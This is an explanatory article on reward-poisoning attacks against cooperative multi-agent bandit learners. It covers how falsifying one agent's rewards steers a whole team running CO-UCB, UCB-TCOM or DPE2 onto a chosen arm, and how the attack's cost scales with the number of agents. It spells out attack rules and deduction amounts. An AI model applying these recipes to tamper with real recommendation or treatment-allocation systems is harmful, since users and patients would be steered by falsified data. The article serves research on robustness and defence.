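# Attacks on cooperative bandit learning, and how their cost depends on the number of agents

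## What is cooperative bandit learning, and how can a learner be misled?

Cooperative bandit learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents repeatedly choose among the same options, learn by trial and error which option gives the best reward, and share what they observe. An agent is any program or machine that makes such choices, such as a website's recommendation engine, a server in a data centre or a drone in a swarm. Sharing lets each agent skip most of the trials it would need on its own. But a false observation from one agent also affects the estimates of all the others, so an attacker who tampers with one agent's feedback may mislead the whole team. Research on this danger began with attacks on a single learner and consists mostly of theorems about how much tampering an attacker needs.

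### The bandit problem and regret

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with different, unknown payout rates has to find the best one by playing. An online shop has a similar problem when it chooses which of ten products to display at the top of its home page. For each visitor, the shop picks one product and gets a reward of 1 if the visitor buys it and 0 otherwise. Each product sells at a fixed rate that the shop does not know, and the shop learns nothing about the other nine products from a visitor's reaction to one. It must either keep trying products that may sell poorly, and lose sales when they do, or risk settling on the wrong one.

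In bandit terminology, each product is an arm, displaying a product is pulling its arm, and each visitor is a round. K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which began the study of attacks on such learners, mentions news recommendation, advertising, search results and the allocation of medical treatment as uses of bandit algorithms.

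The usual yardstick is regret, the reward that a learner loses compared with always choosing the best arm. If μ(i) is the true average reward of arm i, then

regret after T rounds = T · μ(best arm) − the sum of μ(arm chosen) over all T rounds.

Suppose the best product sells to 5% of visitors and the shop always displays one that sells to 4%. The shop loses one sale per hundred visitors, or 10,000 sales in a million visits. This regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to T. A learner with sublinear regret loses less and less per round as it gains experience. Good bandit algorithms do much better than that, with regret that grows like log T. The natural logarithm of one million is about 14, and that of ten million is about 16.

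UCB, short for upper confidence bound, is among the best-known rules that reach this rate. The learner tries every arm once. From then on it computes an index for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest index. The version that Jun and colleagues attack is

index(i) = average(i) + 3σ · √( log t / N(i) ),

where t is the current round, average(i) is the mean of the rewards observed from arm i so far, N(i) is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The term after the plus sign is an allowance for uncertainty. It is large for an arm with few trials, and it shrinks as trials accumulate. Take σ = 0.1 and round 1,000. An arm with ten pulls has an allowance of about 0.25, and an arm with 990 pulls has one of about 0.025. If the rarely tried arm has averaged 0.30 and the familiar one 0.50, their indices are 0.55 and 0.525, and UCB gives the rarely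 tried arm another chance.

The logarithm in the regret comes from this formula. UCB keeps pulling an arm whose average is Δ below the best one only while the arm's allowance is larger than Δ. Setting 3σ√(log t / N) equal to Δ and solving for N gives about 9σ² log t / Δ² pulls, after which UCB doesn't pull the arm again until log t has grown enough. The same calculation, with a gap the attacker has created, gives the cost of an attack.

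### What a team gains by pooling

Suppose the retailer runs M websites, each with its own learner, and each product sells equally well on all of them. If the sites learn alone, each one has to try every poor product for itself. If they pool their records, a trial on any site counts for all of them. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the team regret, summed over all agents, as order K log T with cooperation and MK log T without it. Twenty sites that pool their records therefore lose about as much in total as one site learning alone.

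The saving comes from the pooled estimate, which is the total reward that all agents received from an arm divided by the total number of times they pulled it. Every observation has the same weight in this average, regardless of which agent made it.

How much each agent saves depends on how the agents communicate. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2024), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied agents that pass messages over an arbitrary connected network. They proved that each agent's regret is at most of the order of the best single-agent regret divided by M, plus K² + K√(log T). The added terms do not shrink as the number of agents grows, and a nearly matching lower bound suggests that they are not just an artefact of the proof. The bound does not depend on the network's diameter, which is the longest distance between two agents.

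These figures are for homogeneous teams, in which every agent can choose any of the K arms. In a heterogeneous team, the agents have different sets of arms, as when some of the retailer's sites do not stock every product.

### Who talks to whom

In the simplest arrangement, there is no leader and every agent broadcasts to every other. Zuo and colleagues use one such algorithm, CO-UCB, as their main example of a victim. In each round, each agent pulls the arm with the highest UCB index, computed from pooled estimates, and immediately sends its reward to the others.

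A team can instead have a leader, or a central server, that explores and tells the followers which arm to pull. This takes few messages, but the leader bears nearly all the regret. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023) notes that this can matter in a swarm of drones, where one drone that performs badly may crash into the others. The paper compares six algorithms, all with team regret of order K log T, by the regret of the worst-off agent and the amount of communication. In the table, Δ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, and all entries are orders of growth.

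| Algorithm | Has a leader | Regret of the worst-off agent | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPE2 | yes | K log T | K²M²/Δ² |
| ComEx | no | K log T | KM log T |
| GosInE | no | (K/M + 2) log T | at least log T |
| Dec_UCB | no | (K/M) log T | MT |
| UCB-TCOM | no | (K/M) log T | KM log log T |
| DoE-bandit | no | (K/M) log T | KM log(1/Δ) |

DoE-bandit, Yang and colleagues' own algorithm, lets agents pool their rewards without communicating constantly. Each agent remembers the pooled estimate from the last exchange. Between exchanges, it guesses the current pooled estimate by using its own new rewards in place of its teammates'. If the guess drifts too far from the remembered value, the agent calls for an exchange, collects the others' totals, and broadcasts a new estimate. The agents share a list of candidate arms, and when one agent rules out an arm, it notifies the others, who drop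 it too. Depending on the algorithm, a message may contain single rewards, averages, totals, or just an arm's number.

Agents may also talk only to their neighbours on a network. Madhushani and Leonard (2021) note in *When to Call Your Neighbor* that earlier algorithms needed a number of messages proportional to T because neighbours shared information in every round. Their algorithm, ComEx, sends only the most important observations and gets the same order of team performance from about log T messages. Regret also depends on the shape of the network. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails* (2020), which deals with rewards that are occasionally extreme, the bound on team regret contains a factor equal to the largest number of agents of whom no two are within reach of each other's messages. This factor is 1 if everyone can reach everyone, but on a sparse network it can approach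 M, in which case most of the gain from pooling is lost.

In "federated" bandit learning, the agents, typically phones or the computers of separate organisations, keep their raw records and send a server only summaries, such as an average reward and a count for each arm. The server combines the summaries and returns a common estimate or a recommendation. This restriction is usually meant to protect privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the individual rewards behind a suspicious average.

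### Where an attacker can interfere

The environment generates a reward, an agent records and reports it, and the other agents use the report to update their estimates. Threat models in the literature differ in where false information enters this process and in how they limit the attacker.

Zuo and colleagues let the attacker see the whole team's true rewards but change only those that reach the agents it chooses. These agents honestly follow their algorithm and unknowingly pass on false numbers. An attacked agent is one whose rewards the attacker changes, and an affected agent is one that goes wrong as a result. A team can have many more affected agents than attacked ones.

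Researchers who study defences usually don't specify which agents the attacker reaches. They assume that the changes to all rewards, across all agents and rounds, add up to at most a corruption budget C, and study how regret grows with C. The timing of the changes matters a great deal. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use "attack" for an adversary who acts after seeing which arm the learner pulled, and "corruption" for one who has to fix the false rewards of all arms beforehand. The total for an attack counts only the change to the pulled arm's reward, while the total for corruption counts the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm.

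Suppose an attacker wants to make the shop's best product look bad. An attacker who sees the shop's choice first can wait until the shop displays that product and falsify the sale then. Once the product looks bad, the shop rarely displays it, so the attacker rarely has to act, and a budget of order log T can be enough. An attacker who moves first does not know when the product will appear and must falsify it in all T rounds, which requires a budget proportional to T. A learner can also defend against this attacker by picking arms at random, because the attacker cannot predict the picks. Randomness protects much less against an attacker who has already seen the pick. A guarantee against corruption, where the attacker moves first, therefore does not imply a guarantee against attack, where the attacker sees the choice. The literature uses the word "corruption" loosely, so readers have to check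 which of the two a theorem covers.

Messages can also be corrupted in transit, even when both sender and receiver are honest. *One More Step Towards Reality* (2021) analyses a cooperative algorithm under such interference. Its bound on team regret gains a term proportional to K·M·T·γ·ε, where ε is the level of corruption and γ is the distance that messages travel across the network. Because the term contains T, even a small fixed level of corruption makes the bound linear in T, so it no longer guarantees sublinear regret. This is an upper bound, and an actual attacker may do less damage.

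A Byzantine agent is worse than all of these, because it is a member of the team that may choose any arm and send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. The name comes from a classic puzzle in distributed computing in which generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. Theorems usually limit the number or share of Byzantine agents rather than the size of each lie.

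### What counts as a successful attack

In the single-learner baseline, an attacker can change the rewards before the learner sees them. The attacker wants the learner to choose a target arm that is not the best one. In each round, the attacker sees the chosen arm and its true reward, subtracts an amount α from that reward, and passes the result to the learner. The attack cost is the sum of |α| over all rounds and, for a team, over all attacked agents.

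Jun and colleagues call an attack successful if the learner chooses the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, where o(T) stands for anything that grows more slowly than T. The share of rounds in which the learner picks another arm therefore shrinks towards zero. The attacker also wants to keep the cost low, and later papers include a sublinear cost in the definition of success. Under such an attack, the learner suffers linear regret because it keeps choosing an inferior arm, while the attacker's average cost per round tends to zero.

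This is plausible wherever one computer chooses the arm, another records the outcome, and a third updates the policy. Jun and colleagues describe this arrangement as common in large commercial systems. An intruder where the records are combined sees both the choice and the reward. In one of their examples, the intruder makes a news site repeatedly show the same few articles to readers of a certain political leaning. In another, false outcomes in a clinical trial steer most patients towards one treatment.

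### The attack on UCB, step by step

An attacker who knew the arms' true average rewards could easily mislead the learner. Whenever the learner pulled an arm other than the target, the attacker would reduce the reward by slightly more than that arm's lead over the target. The target would then be the best arm according to the rewards the learner sees. An algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls inferior arms only about log T times, so the attacker would need to alter only about log T rewards.

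Raising the target arm's rewards would require the attacker to alter rewards in almost every round, because a successful attack makes the learner pull the target almost always. Subtracting a fixed amount from the rewards of all other arms requires much less alteration, but it works only if the amount exceeds the largest lead any of those arms has over the target. A real attacker does not know this lead, and may choose an amount that is too small, so that the attack fails completely, or one that changes the rewards more than necessary.

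Jun and colleagues' attack gets by without the true averages. It runs as follows.

1. While the learner tries each arm once, the attacker does nothing.
2. Whenever the learner pulls the target arm, the attacker lets the true reward through.
3. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the observed average of i down to average(target) − 2β − margin. If the average is already that low, the attacker subtracts nothing.
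4. The learner updates its average with the false reward and computes its indices as usual.

The quantity β allows for random error in the measurements. After N pulls of an arm, it is √( (2σ²/N) · log(π²KN²/3δ) ), and with probability at least 1 − δ the true-reward average of every arm stays within β of its real value throughout. The attacker subtracts β twice because the target's average may be too high at the time of the attack and too low later. Even then, arm i stays below the target by at least the margin, which the attacker chooses.

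From here the UCB calculation takes over. The learner returns to arm i only if its allowance for uncertainty outweighs the margin, so the number of pulls of arm i up to round t is at most

2 + 9σ² log t / margin².

With σ and the margin both at 0.1, that comes to about 147 pulls in ten million rounds. The attacker's cost for arm i is at most N(i) times the sum of the arm's lead over the target, the margin, and an allowance for noise. If the margin is about as large as σ, the total cost over all arms is of order (sum of the leads + Kσ) × log T. The cost is lower when the target is nearly as good as its rivals.

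In simulation, the attack did better than the bound. Jun and colleagues ran a two-armed bandit for ten million rounds. UCB chose the inferior arm 156 times without the attack, and in all but two rounds with it. Most of the cost came at the very beginning, because the first large deduction lowered the better arm's average so much that UCB did not choose it again for a very long time.

They also attacked a second rule, ε-greedy, which picks the arm with the highest average except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it picks at random. The attacker cannot influence the random picks, and each one that lands on a good arm adds to the cost of the attack. The total cost is again of order log T. In one experiment, the learner chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

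### When the attacker does not know the algorithm

Both of these attacks are tailored to a particular learning rule. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that does not depend on how the learner chooses arms. The attacker keeps a private record of the true rewards and uses it to estimate how much each arm's average reward exceeds the target's. To avoid underestimating this gap, the attacker adds the two β terms, one for the arm and one for the target. Each time the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts the resulting amount from the reward.

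The method works because a learner with logarithmic regret finds the arm that appears best and rarely strays from it. Liu and Shroff proved that if an algorithm achieves such regret with probability at least 1 − δ, their attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at a cost of order log T. They conclude that no bandit algorithm is immune, but the theorem covers only algorithms that perform well without interference. It does not rule out a resistant algorithm that accepts higher regret when there is no attack. Building on later results, Wang and colleagues state more generally that if an algorithm has regret R without interference, some attack with a budget of order R can force linear regret on it, so a smaller budget is enough to attack a more efficient learner.

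Attacking without knowing the learner's algorithm costs more than using an attack tailored to it. In Liu and Shroff's simulations, with two arms and 100,000 rounds, the general attack cost slightly more than Jun and colleagues' tailored one against ε-greedy, and much more against UCB. UCB keeps going back to neglected arms, and each return adds to the general attack's cost.

They also considered a learner that updates only in batches, like a news site that collects clicks all day and revises its policy at night. The attacker can then use the whole day's data to solve an optimisation problem for the smallest changes to the rewards that make the learner favour the target arm. In 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds, where the target was always the worst arm, every attack worked. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 10% as large as the rewards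 for ε-greedy, less than 2% for UCB, and less than 5% for Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each arm and picks the arm with the highest.

All these results assume that each arm's true rewards vary around a fixed average. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) instead studies learners built for rewards that may change arbitrarily from round to round. An attacker can still make any such learner with sublinear regret choose the target arm in T − o(T) rounds at o(T) cost. The paper also gives a matching lower bound for attackers who do not know the learner's algorithm.

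### How cheap the attack on UCB can get

Jun and colleagues noticed that their attacker could keep its cost below the order of log T if it knew the number of rounds, T, in advance. A margin of about σ√(log T) is wide enough that UCB abandons each arm after a constant number of pulls, which reduces the total cost to the order of Kσ√(log T). They left open whether an attacker who does not know T could achieve the same cost.

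In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Shiliang Zuo (2020) gave an attack whose cost is of order Kσ√(log T), up to factors of log log T, plus the sum of the other arms' leads over the target. The attacker uses a margin that grows with each pull. After the n-th pull of an arm, the attacker pushes its average below the target's by 3σ·1.1ⁿ, plus the usual 2β. An expanded version from 2024, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, replaces 1.1ⁿ with eⁿ. The margin then overtakes 3σ√(log T), the largest allowance an arm can receive under UCB, after about ½ log log T pulls, which is between one and two for ten million rounds.

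The reason why an attacker cannot go much lower fits in a few lines. Suppose the learner pulls some better arm c times in all. By the end the target has so many pulls that its allowance is practically zero, so the other arm's average must have dropped by its lead plus 3σ√(log T / c). To lower an average over c pulls by that much, the attacker has to remove c times as much in total, namely

c · lead + 3σ · √( c · log T ).

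This grows with c, and the √(log T) remains even at c = 1. The 2024 version makes the argument exact for two arms with normally distributed rewards and a large enough T. If the attack cost is below lead + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 UCB pulls the better arm more than T/26 times, so the attack fails. The two bounds have very different constants, but they grow with T at the same rate up to log log factors. Increasing T from ten million rounds to a hundred trillion raises √(log T) from 4.0 to 5.7.

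Thompson sampling is about as vulnerable as UCB, with upper and lower bounds of order √(log T). For ε-greedy, Zuo proved that the attacker needs order log T, so Jun and colleagues' attack on it is essentially optimal. The random picks of ε-greedy make it somewhat wasteful but also harder to mislead, and the 2020 paper suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit.

The lowest-cost attacks place no limit on how far a single reward can move, a limitation Jun and colleagues noted in their own attack. For rewards between 0 and 1, the standard choice of σ is ½, so over ten million rounds a single deduction of 3σ√(log T) is about 6. That would change a purchase from 1 to about −5, which would stand out because the shop's records hold only purchases and non-purchases. An attacker confined to believable records therefore has to falsify more of them.

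## How does tampering with one agent mislead the whole team?

Zuo and colleagues show that an attacker can mislead a homogeneous team through a single agent, because every observation counts equally in a pooled estimate. The attacker changes only that agent's rewards, and all M agents then choose the target arm in almost every round. The bound on the attack cost is of order K log T, like the bound for Jun and colleagues' attack on one learner, and does not depend on M.

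### How CO-UCB pools rewards

The team in the main theorem runs CO-UCB, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents*. They designed it for agents that have different arms, act at different speeds and may receive messages late. Zuo and colleagues attack it in a simpler setting, where every agent has all K arms and acts in every round, and messages arrive without delay.

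Each agent keeps two numbers for each arm i: the pooled estimate and n(i), the number of times the whole team has pulled the arm. From these it computes

index(i) = pooled estimate(i) + √( α log t / (2 n(i)) ),

pulls the arm with the highest index, and broadcasts the reward to all the others. Here α is a setting of the learner, not the attacker's deduction. It has to be larger than 2, and a larger α makes the agents explore more. With α = 4.5 and σ = ½, the allowance for uncertainty is the same as in the single-learner UCB rule that Jun and colleagues attacked, except that n(i) counts everybody's pulls. The constant broadcasting is expensive. Twenty agents that each send every reward to every other agent for 100,000 rounds exchange about 40 million messages.

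All agents have the same data, so they compute the same indices, and an index that misleads one agent misleads all of them. Unless they break ties differently, they also pull the same arm in each round, which gives that arm M observations at once. Because the attacked agent pulls the same arm as the rest of the team, the attacker can always correct the pooled estimate in the same round that honest rewards enter it.

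Yang and colleagues assume that agents broadcast their observed rewards truthfully, an assumption that the attack leaves intact.

### The attack rule

The attacker chooses any one agent and a target arm. In the analysis the target is the worst arm, which costs the most to promote. When the team pulls the target, the attacker does nothing. When it pulls another arm k, the attacker lowers the attacked agent's reward by just enough to satisfy

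pooled estimate(k) ≤ pooled estimate(target) − 2β − margin.

This is Jun and colleagues' condition with pooled estimates in place of one learner's averages. The noise allowance β has the same form as before and depends on how often the whole team has pulled the target. If the right-hand side is called the ceiling, the deduction in a given round is

(pooled total of arm k, including the M new rewards) − n(k) · ceiling,

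or zero if that is negative. The attacker has to see all M rewards of the round before passing on the false one, because the other agents' honest rewards pull the estimate back up. It does not need to know the arms' true averages, the number of rounds or the learner's α.

Suppose the retailer's twenty websites run CO-UCB with α = 3 on five products. After roughly a thousand rounds, the target product has 20,000 pooled observations averaging 0.25. Another product has 340 observations, and the attacker has lowered their average to 0.10. This product's index is about 0.275 and the target's is about 0.273, so all twenty sites display it, and eight of them sell it. Its pooled total rises from 34 to 42, over 360 observations. With 2β at about 0.05 and a margin of 0.1, the ceiling on its average is 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.10, which allows a total of 36. The attacker therefore subtracts 6 from the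 reward of the one attacked site.

If that site made a sale, its record changes from 1 to −5. A larger team requires a larger deduction, and the theorem places no limit on the deduction's size.

### Why the team gives up every other arm

The proof that the attack works follows the one for a single learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two β terms absorb the measurement error, and a non-target arm k stays at least one margin below the target after each attack. Its pooled estimate does not change until somebody in the team pulls it again. The team does so in round t only if the arm's allowance for uncertainty makes up the difference:

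√( α log t / (2 n(k)) ) ≥ margin.

Solving for n(k) gives

n(k) ≤ α log t / (2 · margin²).

The count n(k) includes the pulls of all agents, so the inequality would be the same if one agent had made them all. Twenty agents reach the limit in a twentieth of the rounds that one agent would need.

The published proof omits two details. In Zuo and colleagues' version of CO-UCB, agents know the range of possible average rewards and clip any index that falls outside it, but the proof compares the indices before clipping. The proof also assumes the count stops exactly at the limit, although the last round in which the team pulls arm k can add another M pulls. Jun and colleagues' bound for a single learner includes a small constant for such final pulls. For a team, this constant becomes M, which is negligible if M is much smaller than the limit.

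### What the attack costs

The attacker's deductions for arm k add up to the difference between the arm's true pooled total and its false one. After the most recent deduction, the false average lies exactly at the ceiling, so the attacker has removed

n(k) · [ true pooled average(k) − pooled estimate(target) + 2β + margin ].

Measurement error can make the first two terms differ from the arm's real lead over the target, but only by the noise allowances. The total for arm k is therefore at most n(k) times the sum of its lead, the margin, and four times the noise allowance for n(k) observations. Inserting the limit on n(k) and adding up the K − 1 non-target arms gives Theorem 1:

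attack cost ≤ ( α log T / (2 · margin²) ) · sum of (lead + margin) + a square-root term.

The square-root term comes from the noise allowances and grows roughly like √(log T), up to a log log factor. The leading term is of order K log T when the leads and the margin are fixed.

The total attack cost does not depend on M because pooling has two effects that cancel out. A deduction from one reward has to outweigh honest rewards from all M agents, so it must be about M times as large as in an attack on one learner. But the team also largely stops choosing the arm after about 1/M as many rounds. Zuo and colleagues compare the result to a cost of order (K/M) log T for each of the M agents. Pooling lowers the team's regret in the same way, because every agent learns from each observation.

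The theorem and its proof disagree about how often the team chooses the target. The theorem gives at least

T − (K − 1) · α log T / (2 · margin²),

while the last step of the proof has MT in place of T. MT is right, since n(target) counts the pulls of M agents over T rounds. The printed version is still true, but it is too weak to support the claim that the attack misleads all agents. In a team of twenty, T pulls are only 5% of the total.

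### A worked example

Take T = 100,000 rounds, K = 5 arms, α = 3, a margin of 0.1, and an average lead of 0.3 for the four non-target arms. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.51, so the team pulls each non-target arm at most

3 × 11.51 / (2 × 0.01) ≈ 1,727 times.

The leading term of the cost is then

1,727 × 4 × (0.3 + 0.1) ≈ 2,760.

The cost of misleading a cooperative team by tampering with one agent is the same for two agents as for twenty. If the learners do not share their rewards, the attacker incurs this cost separately for each one, for a total of about 5,500 with two learners and 55,300 with twenty.

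These figures leave out the square-root term. For σ = ½ and δ = 0.1, it adds about 2,100 and raises the full bound to about 4,870. The term does not depend on M either, so including it does not change the comparison with isolated learners.

With twenty agents each playing 100,000 rounds, the team makes two million pulls. At most about 6,900 of them, an average of 345 per agent, go to the four non-target arms, and at least 99.6% go to the target. If the theorem's T were the correct figure, the guarantee would cover less than 5% of the team's pulls.

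If the attacker chooses a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the limit falls from 1,727 pulls to 192 and the leading cost from about 2,760 to 460. The cost is also proportional to the learner's α, so a team that explores twice as much doubles the attacker's cost, but it also loses more reward when there is no attack.

### What the simulation tested

Zuo and colleagues simulated the attack on 20 agents with 20 arms over 100,000 rounds. They drew the arms' average rewards at random between 0 and 5, set α to 4 and the margin to 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. The agents seldom chose the target arm without an attack, but when the attacker changed one agent's rewards, the agents chose it consistently and their regret grew linearly.

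The paper compares this with an attacker who applies the rule to all twenty agents. The curves for regret, choices of the target and cost are nearly the same in both cases. This agrees with the derivation, in which only the total deduction matters, not how the attacker divides it among the agents.

The theorem is the evidence that the cost stays flat as the team grows. The simulation does not test this, because every run had 20 agents.

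### Teams that communicate rarely

CO-UCB agents share every false reward immediately. The appendix to the attack paper also examines UCB-TCOM, whose agents communicate less and so might seem harder to mislead. This algorithm comes from *Achieving Near-Optimal Individual Regret & Low Communications in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), and its agents send fewer messages in two ways.

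The agents stop reporting an arm once it looks clearly better than all the others, because their teammates will pull it anyway and gain little from more reports. For each of the other arms, an agent sends its average reward only when its number of observations has grown by a fixed ratio r. With r = 2, it reports after 2, 4, 8, 16 observations and so on, so it sends only seven or eight messages about an arm it pulls 230 times. All agents base their decisions only on data that everyone has received, so they still pull the same arm in each round.

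Neither measure keeps the false rewards out, because the attacker lowers the rewards of the arms it wants to look bad, and the agents keep reporting on those arms. The target arm soon looks best, even though the attacker never changes the target's rewards.

The delay requires a change to the attack rule. Between two exchanges, the team pulls the same arm for many rounds without updating its estimate, a period that Zuo and colleagues call a phase. The attacker privately tracks the pooled total, including rewards that the agents have not yet shared and its own earlier deductions in that phase. In each round it deducts whatever is needed to keep this private estimate below the ceiling. When the agents exchange their averages at the end of the phase, the new pooled estimate is therefore already below the ceiling.

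UCB-TCOM's allowance for uncertainty is √(2 log t / n), so the team starts a new phase with arm k only if n(k) is at most 2 log t / margin². During the phase, the count can grow by the factor r before anyone updates. The limit on pulls therefore becomes

n(k) ≤ 2r log t / margin².

In the worked example with r = 2, this is about 4,605 pulls per arm, and the leading cost is about 7,370. At least half of that increase comes from the delay. A CO-UCB team with the same allowance (α = 4) would have a leading cost of about 3,680. Rare communication can raise the bound by the factor r, but its order is still K log T, with no dependence on M.

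### Teams with a leader

In DPE2, one agent, the leader, explores and tells the others which arm looks best. *Achieving Near-Optimal Individual Regret & Low Communications in Multi-Agent Bandits* points out that this makes the team vulnerable to an attack on the leader, and states that fully distributed algorithms can tolerate such attacks. That may be true of attacks that disable the leader, but not of false rewards, which an attacker can use to mislead CO-UCB or UCB-TCOM through any agent.

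In DPE2, it does matter which agent is attacked, because the followers only exploit what the leader has found. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes DPE, a closely related algorithm in which the followers report nothing and the leader doesn't use their rewards. An attacker can therefore change every agent's choices in DPE by falsifying the leader's rewards, but falsifying a follower's rewards has no effect on any agent's choices.

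The leader keeps a list of arms that look worse than the current favourite but whose upper confidence bounds are still above the favourite's average. It explores these arms in phases and updates its estimates at the end of each phase. Whenever the leader pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward so that the arm's average will be at least 2β + margin below the target's at the next update. After each phase, the leader ranks the target first and the followers pull it.

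The leader's own pulls of each non-target arm are limited to

α log t / (2 · margin²) + 1.

The leading cost in the worked example is about 2,765, almost the same as for CO-UCB. The followers pull arms at random in the first K rounds, so the guaranteed number of target pulls is M(T − K) minus the leader's explorations. The theorem applies only after a minimum number of rounds, about 6,650 in the example.

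The attack cost for DPE2 does not depend on M, for a simpler reason than in CO-UCB. The followers contribute no data to the leader's estimates, so the attacker has no honest rewards from other agents to outweigh, and misleading the leader costs the same as misleading a single learner. The proof covers a slightly simplified DPE2, in which Zuo and colleagues replaced the original's more refined upper confidence bound, KL-UCB, with the standard one to keep the presentation short.

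The table sets the three attacks side by side, using the numbers of the worked example and leaving out the square-root terms.

| Algorithm | Agent to attack | Limit on pulls of each non-target arm | Leading cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO-UCB | any | α log T / (2 · margin²) | 2,763 |
| UCB-TCOM, r = 2 | any | 2r log T / margin² | 7,368 |
| DPE2 | the leader | α log T / (2 · margin²) + 1, by the leader | 2,765 |

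Zuo and colleagues believe that the method extends to other distributed algorithms, but these are the only ones for which they give theorems.

### Could a cheaper attack work?

Theorem 1 gives an attack cost that is enough to mislead the team, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs that much. In their conclusion, Zuo and colleagues write that no lower bound on attack cost was known even for a single learner, so they could not tell whether the cost of their attacks was of the lowest possible order.

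In making that remark, Zuo and colleagues overlook a result in a paper they cite. In 2020, Shiliang Zuo proved that misleading a single UCB learner costs at least order √(log T), and gave an attack that nearly achieves this. Zuo and colleagues adapted his proof technique for their results on teams with different arms, where they show that some goals require linear cost. They also cite *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* for its lower bound.

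The team attack is not optimal in general, as the single-learner result shows. A team of one agent running CO-UCB is an ordinary UCB learner. For this learner, Theorem 1 gives the team attack, which uses a fixed margin, a cost of order log T. Shiliang Zuo's attack uses a growing margin and needs less. A growing margin would probably reduce the cost for larger teams too, but Zuo and colleagues did not analyse that case.

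For homogeneous teams of two or more agents, the minimum cost remains unproved, and so does the way it depends on M. The argument behind the single-learner bound suggests an answer. If a team pulls a better arm c times in all, the attacker has to remove about

c · lead + √( c · α log T / 2 )

to keep the arm's index below the target's until round T. This amount increases with c. In CO-UCB, c is at least M if all agents try each arm together once. With the numbers of the worked example, the total over four arms is about 18 for a single learner, 98 for twenty agents and 286 for a hundred. This is a rough estimate that ignores measurement error, and nobody should read it as a theorem. But it suggests that the cheapest attack on CO-UCB may cost more as the team grows, while remaining far below the 2,760 that a fixed margin of 0.1 requires. For DPE2, only the leader's pulls count, so the same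 reasoning gives no increase with M.

Lower bounds from other single-learner settings don't transfer directly to the team attack in Theorem 1, which is tailored to UCB-style learners with logarithmic regret. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* considers attackers who do not know the learner's algorithm, and learners whose regret is of order Tᵃ for some a below 1. It proves that any such attack on one of these learners, Exp3, must have a cost of at least order Tᵃ in some task. The paper's own attack matches this bound in an easy scenario, but its cost may reach order T^((1+a)/2) in the general scenario, and the gap remains open.

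Bounded rewards further complicate the attack. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) derives near-optimal attacks on a single UCB learner that starts from existing data, where the attacker plants false records within the permitted range. If the target's average is close to the lowest possible reward, the attacker has little room to place the other arms below it and must also make the target look better. Improving the target accounts for about two thirds of the total cost in the lowest-cost attack. The attack on CO-UCB never changes the target's rewards, so an attacker restricted to believable records could not use the same rule to promote a product that almost nobody buys.

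Some of the same researchers later worked on defences. *Multi-agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops an algorithm for heterogeneous teams that face an unknown corruption budget C. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen) does the same for teams without a central server. Both papers allow the adversary to change the rewards of all agents. If an algorithm guarantees a limit on regret for a given C, an attacker must exceed C to push regret above that limit. This holds only for the algorithm with the guarantee, so it does not show how little corruption an attacker needs to mislead a team running CO-UCB.

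## What grows with the number of agents if the total cost does not?

Misleading a CO-UCB team through one agent has about the same total cost for a large team as for a small one. But the damage and the size of each false reward both grow with the number of agents. The total cost stays flat only if the team is not too large and a single reward can take any value.

### Four measures

The table applies the worked example (five arms, 100,000 rounds, a margin of 0.1) to three team sizes. It assumes that each of the other four arms is 0.3 better than the target, so the team loses 0.3 whenever an agent pulls the target. The table gives only the leading term of each cost.

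| Agents (M) | Total cost | Cost per agent | Reward lost per unit of cost | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,763 | 2,763 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2,763 | 138 | 216 | 8 |
| 100 | 2,763 | 28 | 1,085 | 40 |

The cost per agent is an average over the whole team and falls as 1/M. In the one-agent attack, the attacker changes only one agent's rewards.

Damage per unit of cost rises in proportion to the number of agents, M, because the team's regret is about 0.3 · M · T while the cost stays the same. It also rises with the number of rounds, T, roughly as T/log T. If the agents learned separately, the ratio would stay at 10 however many there were.

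The average deduction is M times the sum of the lead and the margin, or 0.4M in the example, because one false reward must offset a whole round of honest ones. The largest deductions come early, when the noise allowance is wide. With σ = ½, δ = 0.1 and twenty observations of the target, 2β is about 1.05, so the first deduction in a team of twenty is about 29.

The attacker falsifies fewer rewards when the team is larger. It changes at most one reward per round, and a single learner pulls the four rival arms in up to 6,908 rounds, a team of twenty in up to 345 and a team of a hundred in up to 69. Anyone checking the records for extreme values would therefore find fewer in a large team, but each would be much more conspicuous.

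### The cost of pulling in step

The total cost is not completely flat, because the limit of 1,727 pulls per rival leaves out the team's last pull, which can add M observations at once. Lemma 1 in Zuo and colleagues' proof misses them because it compares indices from the end of the previous round. The corrected limit is

α log T / (2 · margin²) + M.

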